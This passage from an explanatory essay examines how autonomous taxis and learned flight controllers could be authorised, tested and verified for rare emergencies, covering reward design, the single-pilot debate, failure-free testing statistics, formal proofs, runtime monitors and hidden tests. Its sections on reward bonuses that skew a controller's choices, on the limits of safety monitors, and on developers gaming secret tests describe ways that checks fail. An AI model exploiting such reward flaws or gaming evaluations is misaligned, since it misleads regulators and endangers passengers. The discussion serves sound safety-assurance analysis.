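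Process rules can make it more likely that someone considers a hazard such as a wildfire before a driverless taxi encounters it. An auditor can check whether the manufacturer looked for such hazards and tested how the taxi responds. If nobody anticipated the hazard, good records will not help the first passengers who face it, although a duty to report the accident might help later passengers.

These rules also leave open who may authorise a machine to break an ordinary rule. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that being able to make a decision differs from being permitted to make it. Yi proposes that regulators and operators list the decisions a machine may make alone, those that need human confirmation, and the emergency decisions it may make immediately, with human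 review afterwards. The taxi's escape would fit the last group. Regulators and operators would still have to define the permitted emergencies broadly enough to cover ones they had not imagined, without letting a taxi drive the wrong way whenever it detected smoke.

### The same problem in a training objective

Designers of a learned controller face a similar choice when they write its reward. Suppose an airliner with 150 people on board loses power in all its engines near a city. It can turn back towards a runway or land on a river. The probabilities and survivor numbers below are invented.

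| Landing place | Probability of landing as planned | Survivors if it does | Survivors if it doesn't | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 0.5 | 150 | 15 | 82.5 |
| River | 0.8 | 140 | 50 | 122 |

The last column is an average weighted by probability. For example, the value for the river is 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 50 = 122.

If the reward is 1 for reaching a runway and 0 for anything else, turning back has an expected reward of 0.5 and the river has none. The controller would turn back even if its chance of reaching the runway were only 1 per cent. A controller scored on expected survivors would choose the river. It would prefer the runway only if the probability *p* of reaching it were high enough that

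150*p* + 15(1 − *p*) > 122,

which requires *p* to be above about 0.79.

The better objective still depends on a good estimate of *p*. If the true probability is 0.5 but the controller estimates 0.9, it will calculate an average of 136.5 survivors from turning back and choose the runway. On average, that mistake would lead to about 40 more deaths. The controller's options must also include the river, and the Rensselaer planner's did not.

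The choice also depends on whether people on the ground are counted. If the chance of reaching the runway were 0.85, turning back would save about 130 people on board, more than landing in the river would. But if falling short would also kill an average of 60 people on the ground, turning back would add 0.15 × 60 = 9 expected deaths, which makes the river slightly better.

Smaller rewards that designers add to guide training can bring the original problem back. If each survivor is worth one point, a bonus of 80 points for touching down on a runway adds 0.5 × 80 = 40 points to the first row of the table. The runway then scores 122.5, slightly more than the river. A large enough penalty for driving the wrong way could similarly keep the taxi in the fire, even if its designers also rewarded saving lives.

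### The dispute over the second pilot

Regulators have already had to apply a standard of competence to a proposal to reduce airline crews. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes plans to begin with the cruise, when one pilot would fly with the help of automation while the other rested. Both would be at the controls for the descent and landing. If this worked, manufacturers could later design airliners for a single pilot throughout the flight.

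In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded from its study of reduced crews that a level of safety equivalent to today's two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The agency was particularly concerned that a lone pilot might be incapacitated, tired or newly awake, with no colleague to check on them. It wanted better cockpit technology before considering single-pilot flights.

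EASA's standard for removing a pilot uses a two-pilot crew, rather than an individual, as the benchmark, and puts the burden of proof on those who want the change. EASA did not measure how many more accidents a single pilot would have, and nobody has good figures for how many accidents the second pilot prevents.

Some independent researchers think the plans leave out much of what the second pilot does. Sami Makaleinen of the Institute for the Future, a research group in California, told a conference in London that pilots calm each other, check each other's perceptions and notice early signs of illness. James Blundell of Cranfield University, who studies how pilots react to sudden events, argues that a colleague can recognise that a pilot is startled and talk them through it. Research on sensors that could do the same is at an early stage. These arguments fit the evidence that surprise makes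 known procedures harder to follow. However, having a second pilot does not always prevent a crash, as Air France 447 showed.

Pilots' unions also argue that crews constantly deal with unexpected faults. A much-cited case is Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people. In 2010 an engine exploded, and debris damaged fuel tanks and cut hundreds of cables. The aircraft's computers produced a flood of messages, and the crew had to ignore some that were meaningless or dangerous. Everyone survived. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, so the flight is better evidence for the value of extra people than for what an ordinary crew of two can do.

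Developers present their systems as a way to reduce human error. Muntean's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a flight in a small Cessna equipped by Merlin Labs. The system understood spoken instructions from a mock air traffic controller, replied by radio and landed in a slight crosswind. A test pilot authorised its turns and was ready to take over. Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, cited the familiar figure that human error causes 80 per cent of accidents. That figure leaves out the accidents that people prevent. He also said that pilotless passenger flights were still far away and that the company wanted AI to work alongside human pilots. Merlin has a US Air Force contract worth more than $100 million to bring its system to C-130 cargo aircraft.

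Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, told CNN that the most important safety feature would always be two well-trained, rested pilots. Both sides have a financial interest, since Merlin sells automation and the unions represent people whose jobs it could replace. Kochenderfer, the Stanford researcher, said newer systems could handle a broader range of unexpected situations than older automation, but that the industry still had much work to do to make them robust and trusted.

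The crosswind landing is evidence of routine competence, which nobody seriously doubts. Garmin's Autoland can already land a working light aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated. The harder case is a damaged airliner whose only pilot is asleep or ill. Removing that pilot too would eliminate fatigue and startle, but it would also remove the person who could overrule the automation. On Qantas Flight 32, the crew rejected a computer prompt to move fuel from undamaged tanks into damaged ones.

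## Testing and proving competence in rare emergencies

Before passengers depend on a machine, its manufacturer has to show that it meets whichever standard regulators choose. Life-threatening emergencies are rare, and some have never happened, so ordinary testing may not include them. Engineers can also search for failures in a simulator, prove that certain errors are impossible, or add a safeguard that takes over when the main controller goes wrong.

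### Counting failure-free hours

The most direct test is to run the machine for a long time and see whether it fails. Suppose it has a constant probability *p* of failing in any hour. The probability that it completes *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. If that probability is only 5 per cent, a clean record lets engineers say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *p*. They therefore need

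e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, which gives *n* = −ln 0.05 ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 1 year |
| One in ten million hours | 30 million | 10 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

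The last row shows the limit that aviation regulators set for a catastrophic system failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, did the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

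Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles almost reach the lower figure, but that figure assumes no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo also drove most of its driverless miles after it had started carrying passengers. It uses a safety case to decide whether software is ready, then checks that decision against the crash record.

Butler and Finelli examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

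The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three programs and use the majority output. If each program fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. Learned controllers trained in the same simulator would probably share weaknesses too, because none of them would have been trained on faults the simulator leaves out.

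Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. Today, 10,000 simulators running 100 times faster than real time would complete three billion hours in about four months. Computing power is therefore a much smaller obstacle, but the test would measure the failure rate in the simulated world. That rate could be good evidence about new variations of known faults if the simulator reproduces their effects accurately and generates them about as often as they really occur. But it wouldn't help testers judge how the system would handle a bent tail that the simulator cannot represent.

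### Testing only the emergencies

Most flying hours are uneventful, so testing them all seems wasteful. If a machine succeeds in a share *s* of emergencies, its chance of *n* successes in a row is *s*ⁿ. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048, if a machine handles 59 emergencies without a failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is above 95 per cent.

Because life-threatening emergencies are rare, even the strictest safety target can look achievable. Suppose that one occurs every million flight hours. A machine that failed in one emergency in 1,000 would then cause one disaster in a billion hours. By the rule of three, about 3,000 straight successes in test emergencies would show with 95% confidence that the machine fails in no more than one in 1,000.

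However, the calculation works only if the emergencies are a random sample of those that will occur in service. If one occurs every million flight hours, aircraft would have to fly three billion hours to produce 3,000 of them. Engineers can avoid some of that flying by recreating past emergencies that human crews faced. But records are incomplete, and a new type of aircraft may fail in ways that older ones did not.

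Engineers usually choose test emergencies from faults they know about. Suppose a controller handles every known fault but fails on every new kind. If new kinds make up a fifth of future emergencies, its true success rate is 80 per cent, but it would pass any number of tests based on known faults. If the 59 tests were a random sample of future emergencies, it would have about two chances in a million of passing them all.

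### How often an emergency is the first of its kind

Engineers can estimate how often new kinds of emergency will occur, even without knowing what they will be. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose an airline has a log of 400 emergencies, and 60 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next emergency will be of a new kind is

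60 ÷ 400 = 15 per cent.

Of the 400 emergencies in the log, 60 are the only example of their kind. Each of those 60 would look new if it were compared with the other 399, and the rest would not. The next emergency is in much the same position relative to the whole log, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is about 60 in 400, or 15%.

However, the estimate is quite uncertain. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes that it varies a lot when the sample is small. Even with 400 emergencies, a cautious formula that works for any mixture of kinds of emergency gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 40 per cent.

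Developers can also mislead themselves by checking the estimate after every test and stopping as soon as it looks good, because they may stop during a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an upper limit that remains valid however often developers check it. On records of AI coding agents, this limit was lower, and so more useful, than limits based directly on the Good–Turing estimate.

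The basic version assumes that each test is an independent draw from real use. An extension allows a different mixture of tests if the developers know how it differs from real use. A software company can collect thousands of ordinary requests from its customers, but an aircraft maker has no similar supply of emergencies.

The estimate also depends on how finely the airline divides emergencies into kinds. If it puts them all in one category, no emergency can be of a new kind. If it records the exact height, weather and damage, all 400 are unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found this effect strongly in data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing the 14 activities in the data by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement produced 78 distinct situations. With a still finer division, situations with fewer than five examples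 made up about 95 per cent of the total.

Li and colleagues suggest defining a failure as new if no existing fix would have dealt with it. For an airline, an emergency would be new if no existing procedure covered it. Many known faults with new values would then count as old, which is reasonable only if the procedures still work at those values.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the frequency of new emergencies, not the machine's performance in them, but it can still be used in a worst-case calculation. If emergencies occur once in a million hours, 15 per cent are new and the machine fails in all the new ones, it will fail 1.5 times in ten million hours. That is 150 times the limit of one in a billion, so the manufacturer would need evidence that the machine survives most new emergencies.

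### Searching a simulator for likely failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a program to search for them. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to examine a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The program controlled everything uncertain in the simulation, such as how the pilots responded, and learned to make the aircraft nearly collide.

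A search that only wanted a collision could invent absurdly unlikely events. The searching program therefore earns a large reward for causing a failure, loses points according to how far the aircraft were from colliding if it does not, and adds

log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each disturbance it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that cause a failure, the search prefers the most likely. For example, one freak gust with a probability of one in a million might crash an aircraft. Five successive gusts, each with a probability of one in ten, might also crash it. The five gusts are ten times as likely, with a probability of one in 100,000, so engineers should deal with them sooner.

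This method is well suited to testing new values of known faults. If the search could vary the height at which the imagined jet's engine stopped, it would probably soon find that one of the two controllers lands short from 1,500 feet. Testers would not have to think of that particular height, but they would have to let the search include heights below the trained range.

The search can also combine known faults in ways engineers did not expect, but it cannot test a bent tail unless the simulator models that damage. When the controller must change its goal, the results depend on how failure is defined. If failure means missing the runway, the search will report every case where the runway is out of range, without showing whether the controller then chose a good field or glided into a town.

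If a search for failures finds none, the machine may be safe or the search may have missed something. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, notes that testing and simulation provide no formal guarantees, and that engineers lack adequate measures of how much a set of tests has covered.

### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input within a range, including those that nobody has tested. Its best-known application to neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original design stored its decisions in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both speeds, and scores five pieces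 of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

Guy Katz and colleagues, including Kochenderfer, published a method for checking these networks in 2017. Each network contains 300 units that calculate max(0, *x*), so each unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For any given combination of these behaviours, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can check exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but the method makes the problem manageable by ruling out huge groups of them at once.

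For 42 of the networks, they proved a property about an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching head-on. The network never rates "no turn" as the best advice if the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and both are flying at more than about 950 feet per second. The proof covers every combination of values in that range, which no number of test flights could do. But at those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so the property alone is weak evidence that they would avoid each other. The researchers also found an input for which one network violated a different required property.

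Avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the network's next input. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed collision-avoidance networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed advice immediately and the intruder flew straight, and still found situations that led to collisions. A network can therefore pass many checks on individual decisions and still be unsafe when it guides an aircraft.

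Verification tools have improved a great deal and now usually settle the ACAS Xu questions within seconds or minutes. Researchers compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Some tools can check image networks with more than 100 million adjustable numbers, though typically only for very small changes to a given picture. *Science of Safe AI* reports that strong guarantees for language models remain difficult in practice, and that verification often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning. "Do not drive on if there is a person under the car" would be one such property, because nobody has a formula for which camera images show a person.

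Engineers can make a system easier to verify by planning for verification when they design it. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler of NASA argued that formal methods are practical only for systems designed to suit them. This requirement favours a small controller with a few inputs over a general model that processes images and text, although the general model is more likely to identify a river as a possible landing site for an aircraft.

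A proof can be stronger evidence than any test when a known type of fault takes new values. Engineers could prove that the imagined jet's controller never changes to the landing configuration too early at any height and distance in a chosen range. The proof would no longer apply if debris bent the tail, because its equations describe an intact aircraft. A proof also cannot show that a controller chooses the right new goal unless someone has first defined the right choice for each situation.

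### A monitor and a fallback

Runtime assurance removes the need to prove anything about the learned controller. A simple, verified monitor checks the controller during operation and switches to a fallback before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. Auto GCAS does this for F-16 pilots, with a roll and pull-up as the fallback.

The monitor must be able to identify the states from which the fallback can still succeed. For the imagined jet, the fallback could be a handwritten program that glides straight to the runway. From 5 kilometres away, the jet needs about 1,300 feet of height for this glide. The monitor can let the learned controller fly as long as the jet has more height than the fallback needs.

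Suppose the engine stops at 1,500 feet, and the faulty controller immediately changes to the steep landing configuration. The jet has 200 feet (61 metres) to spare, and loses that margin at a rate of

1 ÷ 9 − 1 ÷ 17.25 ≈ 0.053 metres for each metre it travels.

The margin would last about 1.1 kilometres. A monitor that stepped in within that distance could retract the flaps and wheels and still reach the runway, even with no information about why the controller had made the mistake. A real monitor would have to act earlier, to allow for wind and the time needed to retract them.

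The method therefore works well for new values of known faults, and even for new kinds of error inside the learned controller, but less well when the aircraft itself has changed. With a bent tail, the estimate of how much height the fallback needs may be wrong, and the fallback may be unable to fly the aircraft at all. *Science of Safe AI* identifies another limit: a monitor in service usually has no independent source of truth to check its readings against.

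A change of goal is harder still. If the jet is 30 kilometres from the runway when its engine stops, the monitor has no safe fallback from the beginning. It might even do harm. A monitor that forbade descending low away from a runway would have interfered with the landing on the Hudson. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) write in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that engineers can apply safety thresholds to many kinds of AI system, but that switching to a traditional system at the threshold limits what the AI can do. A simple monitor cannot distinguish a mistake from a good improvisation when both look dangerous.

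### Guarantees outside the design domain

SAVE, a method from the University of York and the Cyprus University of Technology, is designed to keep its guarantees when a machine leaves its operational design domain (ODD). *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an autonomous ship. Engineers first divide the ship's surroundings into 18 situations, based on how many vessels of each of two types are nearby (none, few or many) and whether the time to a possible collision is short or long.

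Simulations give the probability of moving from each situation to every other one or to a failure. As the ship sails, the software updates these probabilities and recalculates the risk. If the risk exceeds a limit, the software finds the most dangerous situation and blocks the ship from continuing through it. It recalculates the risk and repeats the process until the remaining plan meets the requirements or the software has blocked too many situations.

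Vázquez and colleagues tested SAVE in 20 simplified simulations in which conditions had changed enough to break at least one requirement. The ship met all its requirements in 14 of the simulations with SAVE and in none with a fixed controller.

However, the requirements were very weak. The probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations had to be below 0.95. A ship could meet that requirement with a risk of almost 6 per cent in each situation, if the risk were the same in all of them, since 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058. The test shows that the software can recalculate and adapt during a voyage, but not that the resulting voyage would be acceptably safe.

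The guarantee also depends on engineers listing every situation and failure beforehand. The experiments represented unforeseen conditions by randomly changing the probabilities of moving between the listed situations and failures, which most resembles a known fault taking a new value. If a failure is missing from the list, the software has no probability to update for it, the same problem that a zero prior causes in Bayes' rule.

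Blocking a situation meant making an emergency stop. In the mathematical model, a stopped ship stays where it is and cannot go on to fail. That may be a fair approximation in open water, but it assumes a safe fallback, which an aircraft without working engines does not have.

### Hidden emergencies

Testers can also change a task without warning. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019, did this to AI agents in tasks that included Monopoly, a game similar to Minecraft and balancing a pole on a moving cart. An agent played normally for a while, and then the rules, objects or physics changed in ways its developers had not seen. The programme also produced the novelty hierarchy that Chadwick and colleagues used.

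The evaluators measured how soon the agent noticed the change, how often it raised a false alarm and how well it performed afterwards. In some trials they told the agent that something had changed, so that they could test how well it coped with novelty separately from whether it noticed it.

The change usually lasted many rounds, so an agent could lose several games while it learned the new rules. An emergency test would have to count the first attempt. The emergency would also have to keep developing while the machine was reasoning, unlike in the simulated cockpit, where a fire paused until the language model made its next move.

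Hidden tests are probably the best way to examine how a machine handles new kinds of fault and changes of goal before it enters service. The examiners need to imagine only some emergencies that the developers left out, not every possible one. They could bend the simulated aircraft's tail, or stop its engine with no runway in range and ask experienced pilots to judge the machine's choice of landing site. But 59 successes would support a 95 per cent success rate only for the sorts of emergency these examiners invent, and real accidents may differ in ways that neither the examiners nor the developers expect.

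A hidden test also loses its value once people know what is in it. Developers can add a published emergency to the training data, and a high score then shows only that the system has trained on it. Pilots have the same problem. In Landman's study, predictable practice left most pilots unprepared for a combination of familiar failures.

A secret test can lose value even if examiners reveal only whether each machine passed. If passing means handling all 20 emergencies in a set, a controller that handles 90 per cent of emergencies has a 12 per cent chance of passing. If its developers submit 20 versions that are no better, and their results are independent, there is a more than 90 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Examiners would therefore need to limit the number of attempts or keep inventing new emergencies, and each good one takes expert work to design and simulate.

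### What pilots' own tests establish

Regulators require airline pilots to pass regular simulator checks, not to provide three billion hours of evidence. The checks include a few emergencies, such as an engine failure during take-off. Regulators publish most of the required manoeuvres, so pilots can rehearse them. Such a check would be an extremely weak statistical test of an unknown machine. Five successes in a row show with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is above about 55 per cent, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05, and this result applies only to emergencies like those in the check.

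The checks show that a pilot can follow known procedures, and perhaps cope with some new variations of known faults. They rarely show whether the pilot could handle a new kind of fault or abandon the original destination in time. The crews in the surprise experiments had also passed their checks. Regulators rely on a pilot's wider experience as evidence of these abilities, but it falls far short of proof.

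Machines have one advantage in testing because every copy of a program is the same. A million hours flown by one version are evidence about all its copies, whereas one pilot's record is only indirect evidence about another pilot. But each software update makes the earlier hours less reliable as evidence.

A manufacturer could realistically show that its machine causes fewer accidents overall than crews do. NASA gives figures of one accident for about 629,000 flights, with human error contributing to up to 80 per cent of accidents, or one accident involving human error in roughly 790,000 flights. By the rule of three, a machine would need about 2.4 million flights without causing an accident to show that it does better. Cargo aircraft could make these flights without passengers.

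Those flights would include very few such emergencies. At two hours each, they would total about 4.7 million hours. If there is one life-threatening emergency per million hours, and 15 per cent of these emergencies are of a new kind, the machine would face about five emergencies, and probably none or one of a new kind.
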